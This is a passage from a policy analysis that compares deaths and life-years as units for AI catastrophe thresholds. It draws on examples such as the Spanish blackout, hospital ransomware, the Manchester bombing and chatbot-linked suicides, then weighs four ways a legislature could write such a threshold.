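An earlier analysis of the Spanish blackout, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), found a different age pattern. It estimated 147 extra deaths, mostly among people aged 65 to 84. With the same typical ages, the average loss is about 11 years per death, so the disagreement about ages hardly affects the average. The uncertainty in the death count is a larger problem, because the interval runs from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. Of the 162 comparable three-day periods in the analysis, 11 had a larger excess,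 so chance could have produced this one.

Even if the blackout caused the deaths, it may have brought them forward by only a few days. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess of deaths over the full week, and suggest that some very frail people died slightly earlier than they otherwise would have. If all 167 people died a week early, Spain lost about three life-years, compared with about 1,650 using the life table. The weekly figure is too imprecise to show which is closer, because including days on which the blackout had little effect adds random variation.

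Their results for Portugal show another weakness of life-years. They found almost no excess deaths there overall, but 25 more deaths than expected among men under 65, which they think may be due to chance. If those men were 50 on average, they lost about 800 life-years, or half the Spanish total. A few uncertain deaths among younger people can greatly change a life-year estimate while hardly changing the death count.

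### Ransomware attacks on hospitals

Ransomware locks an organization out of its computers until it pays. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay identified 74 attacks that affected 163 American hospitals from 2016 to 2021. They compared Medicare patients who were in a hospital when an attack began with patients who had left in the previous five weeks, and made the same comparison at hospitals not under attack.

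In a later version of the study, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay found that the attacks raised the share of these patients who died in the hospital by 1.27 to 1.40 percentage points, from about 3.7%. SecureWorld (2024) puts the total at 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or fewer than one death per attack.

Medicare inpatients in the study's hospital markets were 73.8 years old on average. An American of that age can expect about 13 more years, but someone ill enough to die in the hospital probably had fewer left. The earlier version found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days. Some of the patients who died in the hospital may have been within weeks of death anyway, or the study may have been too small to detect a rise.

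Medicare mostly covers people over 65, so the study provides little evidence about younger patients. Two-thirds of the attacked hospitals had maternity units. One newborn's death accounts for about as many lost life-years as six deaths at age 73.8, so even a few newborn deaths would change the average.

### Attacks on crowds and chemical releases

A bombing kills whoever is there, so the victims' ages depend on the target. The 2017 bombing of a pop concert at Manchester Arena killed 22 people aged 8 to 51, ten of them under 20. These ages imply that victims lost an average of between 45 and 65 years of life. The average might well be half that for an attack on a church or an opera house.

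A chemical release over a residential district would reach people of all ages. If everyone there faced the same risk and the district had the country's mix of ages, the average loss per death would be 45.8 years, Goldstein and Lee's figure for the US population. It would probably be somewhat lower, because gas is more dangerous to people with weak lungs and many old people cannot leave quickly. A release in a rush-hour subway would kill fewer children and fewer retired people. Commuters aged 40 would lose 41 years each, so the average might be about the same.

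### Suicides linked to chatbots

American lawsuits link chatbots to the suicides of at least six people. Fortune (2025) describes the case of the youngest, who was 14, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports another, aged 16. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, lists four more, aged 17, 23, 26 and 48. Based on the life table, these six people lost an average of 56 years of life each.

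Courts have not established that the chatbots caused these deaths. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the 16-year-old's death and points to his earlier problems. It also says ChatGPT referred him to crisis lines and other help more than 100 times, according to the think tank AEI.

Six lawsuits are also a poor guide to who is at risk. Parents of a teenager may be more likely to sue than relatives of a middle-aged man, and lawyers may be more willing to take the case. If the typical victim were 48, the average loss would be about 34 years. The life table also assumes average health, which some of these people may not have had.

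### The events side by side

| Event | Deaths | Victims' ages | Life-years lost per death | Total life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, US scenario | 1,000,000 | average about 80 | 11.7 (Goldstein and Lee) | 11.7 million |
| Influenza, US, 1918 | 675,000 | average about 30 | 38.8 (Goldstein and Lee) | 26.2 million |
| Texas blackout, 2021 | 246 | 147 aged 60 or older (Insurance Journal) | 22 (19 to 28), calculated | 5,400 |
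| Spanish blackout, 2025 | 167 (28 to 300) | about 149 aged 65 or older (Konstantinoudis and Riou) | 10, or almost none if deaths came days early, calculated | 1,650, or about 3 |
| New York blackout, 2003 | about 90 | largest rise at 65 to 74 (Konstantinoudis and Riou) | 13 to 20, calculated | 1,200 to 1,800 |
| Hospital ransomware, US, 2016–2021 | 42 to 67, Medicare only | inpatients average 73.8 (Neprash and colleagues) | up to 13, calculated | up to 900 |
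| Manchester Arena bombing, 2017 | 22 | 8 to 51 | 45 to 65, calculated | 990 to 1,430 |
| Suicides in chatbot lawsuits | 6 | 14 to 48 | 56, calculated | 340 |

The calculated figures for young victims are slightly too low for a fair comparison with the COVID-19 figure, because the life table Goldstein and Lee used for COVID-19 allows for future gains in survival and the 2024 table doesn't.

### Which rankings change

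Suppose event A kills more people than event B, but A's victims lose fewer years each. Write D for the number of deaths and y for the life-years lost per death. Event B is worse in life-years if

D(A) / D(B) < y(B) / y(A)

Suppose A is an epidemic with COVID-19's age pattern and B kills Americans of all ages at random. The average death takes 11.7 life-years in A and 45.8 in B. The right-hand side is then 45.8 / 11.7, so one death in B takes as many life-years as about 3.9 deaths in A.

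For example, suppose a nerve agent kills 10,000 people at random. A COVID-like virus that killed 30,000 would be three times as bad measured in deaths, but less bad measured in life-years (351,000 lost against 458,000). If the virus killed 50,000, it would be worse in both units. The ranking depends on the unit only when the virus kills between 10,000 and about 39,000 people.

Discounting future years at 3% lowers the 3.9 figure to roughly 2.5. Reducing the COVID-19 loss by 12% to allow for victims' existing illnesses, as in the Hungarian data, raises it to about 4.4.

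In the table, switching from deaths to life-years most clearly reverses the order of COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza, and of the Manchester bombing and six years of hospital ransomware. Ransomware killed two to three times as many people as the bomb, but its victims lost fewer years in total, even on generous assumptions. The ransomware total combines many separate attacks, which the single-incident rule in state law would not allow. It also leaves out patients who were not on Medicare, and a few dozen deaths among them could put ransomware ahead in life-years too.

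Most other pairs keep their order. In both units, the Texas blackout is the worst of the smaller events and the six suicides come last. The Spanish and New York blackouts may be too close to rank by life-years, because Spain had nearly twice as many deaths but New York's victims may have lost twice as many years each. If the Spanish deaths came only days early, however, New York's loss was hundreds of times as large.

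The choice of unit also rarely changes whether a blackout or a COVID-like epidemic is worse. Each Texas death took 1.9 times as many years of life as a COVID-like death, and each Spanish death took slightly fewer. An epidemic that killed more than twice as many people as a Texas-style blackout would therefore be worse in both units. The contrast between an epidemic that kills old people and an infrastructure failure that kills working-age people holds only for some types of failure. A crash of air traffic control systems might fit it, but the blackouts don't.

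### How much the unit matters

Forecasts of AI harms vary much more than the ages of victims do. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks might be over the next five years. Their Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is the one that set the threshold for catastrophe at more than a million deaths. The level below that, "severe", runs up to a million deaths, and the next one down, "substantial", covers 1 to 99 casualties. The largest toll in the "severe" level is therefore about 10,000 times the smallest.

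The experts gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies added no new safeguards. They also gave many risks a substantial chance of causing harm at the middle levels. Saeri and colleagues interpreted this as uncertainty about how large the harm would be, not about whether it would happen. The levels also cover financial and social harm, so the experts weren't always thinking of deaths, and their answers are opinions rather than measured frequencies.

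Restating this scale in life-years would reclassify only events near a boundary. The deaths of a million randomly chosen Americans would amount to 45.8 million lost life-years. If that became the threshold for catastrophe, a COVID-like epidemic would have to kill 3.9 million people to reach it. One that killed 2 million would drop from catastrophic to severe, while one that killed 20 million would stay in the same category.

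A simple model shows how often the unit would matter when forecasts are this uncertain. Suppose forecasters expect the same number of deaths from a COVID-like virus and from an attack that kills at random. Each forecast could easily be ten times too high or too low (a standard deviation of one power of ten), and the errors are independent. The table shows the chance that the virus turns out worse than the attack.

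| Expected deaths from the virus | Chance it is worse by deaths | Chance it is worse by life-years |
|---|---|---|
| same as the attack | 50% | 34% |
| 10 times the attack | 76% | 61% |
| 1,000 times the attack | 98% | 96% |

Changing the unit makes little difference unless the forecasts are close. Halving the forecasters' uncertainty would make the unit matter more in the first row, where the chance would fall to about 20%.

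Even after a disaster, the method of counting deaths can matter more than the unit. New York's 90 extra deaths were 15 times the official count of six, and Spain's 167 extra deaths were about 24 times the seven that officials confirmed. The differences between the age patterns in the table are all smaller than these.

Someone could fairly object that large errors elsewhere are no reason to ignore a smaller one that analysts know how to correct, especially when the large uncertainties affect both sides of a comparison equally. Suppose a company can screen for only one of two viruses, one like COVID-19 and one like the 1918 influenza. If the same attackers might use either, and each would kill about as many people, the unknown chance of an attack cancels out. Screening for either is then about equally valuable when measured in deaths, but screening for the influenza-like virus is about four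 times as valuable when measured in life-years.

The choice of unit matters most when an event brings deaths forward by only days. The 167 deaths in Spain amount to between three and 1,650 life-years lost, depending on how frail the victims were. Blackouts and ransomware kill many people who are already ill, so for these events the victims' frailty may matter more than their ages.

### When almost everyone dies

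The share of people killed and the share of life-years lost converge as an event approaches killing everyone. The million COVID-19 deaths that Goldstein and Lee consider would be about 0.3% of the US population but only 0.08% of its remaining life-years, so the first share is 3.9 times the second. If everyone died, both shares would be 100%, and the average loss per death would equal the population average of 45.8 years.

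The convergence doesn't depend on which ages the event hits hardest. Let f be the fraction of Americans who die, and assume that the survivors would have had no more than 90 years left each on average. The life-years lost per death must then lie between

(45.8 − 90 × (1 − f)) / f and 45.8 / f

The average loss per death is between 41 and 51 years if 90% of people die, and between 45 and 46 if 99% die. The upper limits assume that the survivors had no years left to live. Two events that large would rank the same way in either unit unless their death tolls were very close. A world average would differ from the American one because other countries have different ages and life expectancies, but it would also be a single constant.

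Counting life-years still makes near-extinction look worse relative to a smaller disaster that kills mainly old people. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which participants gave human extinction from AI roughly a 3% chance this century. For today's US population of 330 million, a 3% chance of everyone dying amounts to 9.9 million expected deaths. The expected loss is about ten times that of a pandemic like COVID-19 that is certain to kill a million people when measured in deaths, and about 39 times when measured in life-years.

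Neither unit counts people who would have been born later. The claim that extinction is worse than the death of everyone now alive therefore needs a separate premise, such as that it is bad for possible future people never to live. The deprivation account doesn't supply that premise, because it compares a shorter life with a longer one for the same person, and someone who is never conceived has neither. Chin's definition of existential risk, as a threat to "humanity's long-term potential", also goes beyond deaths and life-years.

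Adding the premise would change the totals greatly. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year. A century of births at that rate, with 79 years of life each, comes to about 28 billion life-years, nearly twice the 15 billion that people now living in the country have left.

An analyst who counts the future people lost to extinction should also count those lost to smaller events. An attack that kills a thousand 20-year-olds prevents many births, while a heatwave that kills a thousand 85-year-olds prevents none. Including future people would therefore widen the gap between the losses counted for young and old victims in ordinary disasters, unless other families had more children to make up for the lost births.

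## Which unit suits which use of a threshold

A death count suits laws that companies must apply before any harm has happened, as well as duties to report incidents. Life-years are more useful for comparing risks and deciding what to test first, because analysts can show both figures and no one's legal duties depend on which they prefer.

The people applying a threshold need a unit they can measure in time and a court or regulator can check. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), from an Oxford research group, says that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and governments to enforce them. It also warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold, so the unit should be hard to manipulate. The unit should also treat people as equals and reflect the differences that matter to the decision. These last two requirements are in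 tension, since a death count treats people equally by ignoring how much life each of them lost.

### Fifty deaths in life-years

If 50 deaths were spread evenly over the US population, the victims would lose an average of 45.8 years of life each, or 2,290 in total. Suppose a legislature replaced the 50-death threshold in the state AI laws with one of 2,290 life-years. The table shows how many deaths it would take to reach the new threshold. The rows for single ages use the 2024 life table by Arias and colleagues, and the other two rows use Goldstein and Lee's averages.

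| Victims | Life-years lost per death | Deaths needed |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 79.0 | 29 |
| Aged 13 | 66.6 | 35 |
| Aged 19 | 60.7 | 38 |
| Americans of all ages, at random | 45.8 | 50 |
| Aged 40 | 41.0 | 56 |
| COVID-19's age pattern | 11.7 | 196 |
| Aged 85 | 6.7 | 342 |

Because the two sources use different life tables, a fully consistent calculation would need slightly fewer teenagers.

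Older people would object most strongly to the new threshold. Under it, a virus like COVID-19 could kill 195 people without counting as a catastrophe, nearly four times the number of deaths that counts as one today. The "senior death discount" that protesters defeated in 2003 was 37%, but under the new threshold a death at 85 would count for 85% less than the average death. Emergency officials would also object, because an engineered virus that has killed 195 people may go on to kill thousands.

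AI companies might object to the figures for teenagers because they would have to plan for smaller attacks on schools. Harris would object to counting the deaths of 38 people aged 19 as a catastrophe but not the deaths of 55 people aged 40. Anyone who accepts McMahan's view of infant death would reject the top row.

The current rule has results just as hard to defend. The deaths of 51 people aged 85 exceed California's threshold and the deaths of 49 people aged 15 do not, even though the older group loses 342 years of life and the younger group loses 3,165.

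A law that sets its threshold in life-years would also have to name its life table. If it used separate tables by race, reaching 2,290 life-years would take the deaths of 60 Black 40-year-olds but only 49 Asian 40-year-olds, which no legislature should accept. The choice matters even with a single table for everyone, because switching from the American table to the global reference table would cut the number of deaths needed at age 65 from 117 to 90.

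Injuries also need a rule, because the state laws count them and a measure of life-years lost does not. If the law used DALYs, and paralysis took the equivalent of 18 healthy years from a person with 40 years left, an attack would have to paralyze 128 such people to reach the threshold, compared with 51 under the current laws. People with spinal injuries could fairly ask why their injuries now counted for less.

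All these disputes matter to the state threshold only for death tolls between about 29 and 500. No incident that killed fewer than 29 people could reach 2,290 life-years, and almost any incident that killed more than 500 would, since even 500 deaths at age 90 amount to 2,300 life-years. For a threshold of 1,000 deaths, the range would be about 580 to 10,000.

### A trigger applied before any harm

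A company that applies California's definition to a new model doesn't know how many people an attack would kill or how old they would be. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed that companies still estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, but use the estimates mainly to help set capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a company adds safeguards. Koessler and colleagues thought risk estimates were too unreliable to determine decisions alone.

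Later work has not solved that problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model these risks. California and the EU expect companies to assess the risks but largely leave the method open.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out a calculation that would let outsiders compare companies:

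expected harm = attacks per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack

They measured harm in dollars for cyberattacks and in casualties for biological attacks. They chose not to convert casualties into dollars because people would dispute the conversion. However, they judged the biological evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold, and they did not quantify the attacks per year or the casualties per attack.

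A forecast in life-years would multiply the expected deaths by another uncertain number, the years lost per death. This adds little error when the forecast of deaths is already very uncertain. For example, if the forecast of deaths could easily be off by a factor of ten, the years per death could be off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, then the combined forecast could be off by a factor of about 11. The extra uncertainty is therefore a weak reason to reject life-years.

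A better reason is that companies could manipulate an estimate of life-years. Suppose a company expects an attack with an engineered virus to kill 100 people. The attack would take 1,170 life-years if the virus had COVID-19's age pattern, which is below the threshold of 2,290, but 3,880 if it had the age pattern of the 1918 influenza. A company that would rather not deal with the risk can assume COVID-19's pattern, and a regulator has no outbreak to check that assumption against. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds already give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. The incentive would be stronger under a law like Anthropic's draft, where the government would have to prove its case to a judge before blocking a model.

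Companies can already bias the estimated number of deaths more than the estimated ages of those who die, so counting deaths does little to solve the problem, but it does leave the two sides with one fewer assumption to dispute. A DALY forecast would add several, because it also requires estimates of how many people would be injured, how severely, and how long their injuries would last.

Victims' ages also rarely affect a company's decision. Its staff test whether a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and the result doesn't depend on who would catch it. Other industries also set limits without using ages. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the British nuclear limits, under which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

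Many companies have not yet set a threshold even in deaths. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google DeepMind's framework 4% on setting a risk tolerance, and recommended stating the maximum acceptable risk as a probability and a severity, measured in units such as lives lost or economic damage. Agreeing on a number of deaths would be a larger improvement than choosing a finer unit such as life-years lost.

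### Reporting an incident afterwards

After an explosion, rescuers usually know roughly how many people died before they know who the victims were. Investigators learn the victims' ages within days or weeks, but doctors may need years to learn how long the survivors' injuries will last. A count of deaths and injuries therefore suits a 15-day reporting deadline, like California's, better than life-years do, and much better than DALYs do.

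Early counts are often incomplete, but an incomplete death count can still trigger a duty. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats public databases of AI incidents, which collect news reports, as a lower bound on the true harm. If reporters have confirmed 60 deaths, the incident has passed a threshold of 50 deaths, whatever investigators find later. Without the victims' ages, those 60 deaths could represent anywhere from 276 life-years lost, if all the victims were 90, to 3,996, if all were 13. No one could then tell whether the incident had passed a threshold of 2,290 life-years.

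A court could eventually verify the number of life-years lost, using death certificates and a life table named in the law. But a company might argue that the victims of a hospital cyberattack were already dying and had lost only weeks. The law would have to either ignore the victims' illnesses, which might overstate the loss, or let lawyers argue about each patient's prognosis. Counting deaths avoids the dispute over prognosis, but lawyers could still argue about whether the attack caused each death.

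Life-years work better when harm shows up only in death rates, as it does with air pollution. A reporting law could cover such cases with a separate rule requiring developers to report any credible estimate of lost life they learn of. Other incidents could then be assessed without a life table.

Regulators still need to know the victims' ages to decide what to do next. A chatbot that harms mostly 14-year-olds calls for different safeguards from one that gives bad drug advice to 80-year-olds. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) organizes its record of AI harms by the victims' stage of life to show who is vulnerable, and doesn't weigh one group's deaths against another's. It also argues that public statistics miss much of the harm because California and the EU set their reporting thresholds too high, even though documented incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Requiring more life-years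 lost before a company must report would cause the statistics to miss even more of the harm to old people.

### Choosing what to test first

To decide which capabilities to test first, a company only has to rank the dangers. It can do this once by expected deaths and once by expected life-years lost. Most pairs of dangers will keep the same order. Where two switch places, staff have to give a reason for testing one before the other instead of relying on the choice of unit.

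Since no court reviews the ranking, a company could choose whichever unit puts the cheapest test first. Publishing the method in advance would make that harder. Equal treatment still matters here, because if the company releases a model before running the later tests, the people those tests would have protected bear the risk.

A company should also consider how hard a danger is to defend against, which neither unit measures. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests starting with dangers that have few workable defenses, and notes that physical protection against biological or chemical weapons is often slower and more expensive than patching software. A virus that mainly threatens old people and has no vaccine might therefore deserve testing before a cyberattack that threatens younger people but has a ready fix.

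In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They considered ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democratic norms, which a count of deaths or life-years would leave out.

### Comparing expected harm across risks

Comparing risks requires a common unit, and this is the use for which life-years have the strongest case. An analyst can state the assumed ages, and a reader who disagrees can change them and redo the calculation. DALYs can also include injuries, which matters when comparing an attack that would mostly kill people with one that would mostly maim them. Koessler and colleagues suggest expected fatalities as a common unit for cyber and weapons risks. That unit is simpler but leaves out ages and injuries.

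Money is the only one of these units that can also include damaged property. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes people would pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death, or $10 million per expected death. On that assumption, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce catastrophic AI risk could be justified if the risk arises within the next 20 years and the spending is effective enough. The price is subject to all the disputes about the value of a statistical life, and using a single price for everyone again ignores age.

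Expected harm is a different quantity from the harm in a legal threshold, whatever the unit. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people amounts to 50 expected deaths a year, the same as 50 unrelated errors a year that each kill one person. Only the attack could meet a definition limited to single incidents. Anterola and colleagues make the same point about their cyber estimates, in which most of the damage comes from many small crimes.

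A few researchers already use life-years or DALYs to compare AI risk with other causes. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, a tool for comparing charitable projects, expresses the benefits of reducing existential risk, treating diseases and improving animal welfare in the equivalent of DALYs averted per $1,000. Its results for existential risk depend far more on how long humanity survives and how fast it spreads through space than on the value of individual lives.

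Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses life-years to ask when people should launch AI that could either kill everyone or cure aging. In the simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, the launch raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any x below about 97%. But the same calculation would justify a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% their 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years. Most people would find that monstrous. Bostrom presents the model as one way of looking at the decision, not as a law. Still, this result is a good reason for a catastrophe threshold to count only the years people lose, without subtracting the years others gain.

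No AI law, company framework or research paper seems to have proposed a catastrophe threshold in life-years or DALYs, though a suggestion in an agency's consultation papers would be easy to miss. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* comes closest when it remarks that people might accept different risks if they measured the effect on "quality of life" instead of the number of lives lost. Its example severity scale still counts deaths, in bands of 0–10, 11–100 and upward. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, also base their severity levels on deaths and then find equivalents for other kinds of harm.

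A method for comparing risks can also be used to regulate them. AIGI (2025), an Oxford group that works on AI governance, describes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with required safeguards for each tier. Once a company's duties depend on its system's tier, it has the same reason to assume victim ages that lower its estimate as it would under a life-year law.

### Four ways to write the threshold

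A legislature could set a threshold in deaths, in life-years, or in both, with either one being enough. It could also keep the death threshold and require companies to report victims' ages, which gives the same results as deaths alone in the table below. The table uses thresholds of more than 50 deaths and at least 2,290 life-years.

| Event | Life-years lost | Deaths alone | Life-years alone | Either one |
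|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 deaths at age 15 | 2,907 | no | yes | yes |
| 45 deaths at age 40 | 1,845 | no | no | no |
| 60 deaths at age 85 | 402 | yes | no | yes |
| 100 deaths, COVID-19's age pattern | 1,170 | yes | no | yes |
| 600 deaths, COVID-19's age pattern | 7,020 | yes | yes | yes |

The best argument for counting only deaths is that anyone can apply the rule without deciding how much an old person's life is worth. But the deaths of the 45 children at the school would not legally count as a catastrophe, which is the best argument against the rule. Lowering the threshold to include the school would also include every other event with 45 deaths.

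A threshold set only in life-years would include the school case and reflect how much life an attack took. But it would remove protection that old people have now. The 100 deaths in the fourth row would no longer count as a catastrophe, solely because of the victims' ages. A legislature would need a very good reason to make that change, and it couldn't cite better measurement, because deaths are easier to count than life-years in the sudden attacks these laws mostly cover.

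If a law counted events that met either a death threshold or a life-year threshold, every event that counts today would still count. The state laws already join casualties and property damage with "or", so the form would be familiar. But the life-year threshold could only add incidents with 29 to 50 deaths, and forecasts of AI attacks are far too rough to distinguish 45 deaths from 55. A legislature worried about those incidents could set the threshold at 29 deaths without using a life table. That would cover more events than necessary, but for a law that mainly requires companies to plan, the extra burden would probably be small.

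Keeping the death trigger and reporting ages alongside it seems the best of the four options. Before an incident, a company would state the ages it had assumed for victims. Afterwards, it would report their actual ages as investigators established them. Researchers could then calculate life-years with any life table they chose, and the company's legal duties wouldn't depend on the result. John Graham made much the same request in 2003, when he asked American agencies to report life-years alongside lives.

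This design leaves the school below the threshold. Publishing ages could also lead people to dismiss a disaster because most of its victims were old, as some commentators did with COVID-19. In a small incident, exact ages might identify the dead. A regulator could keep the exact ages and publish five-year bands, provided that the bands continued well past 70, because a single wide group for the oldest victims can greatly overstate the years lost.
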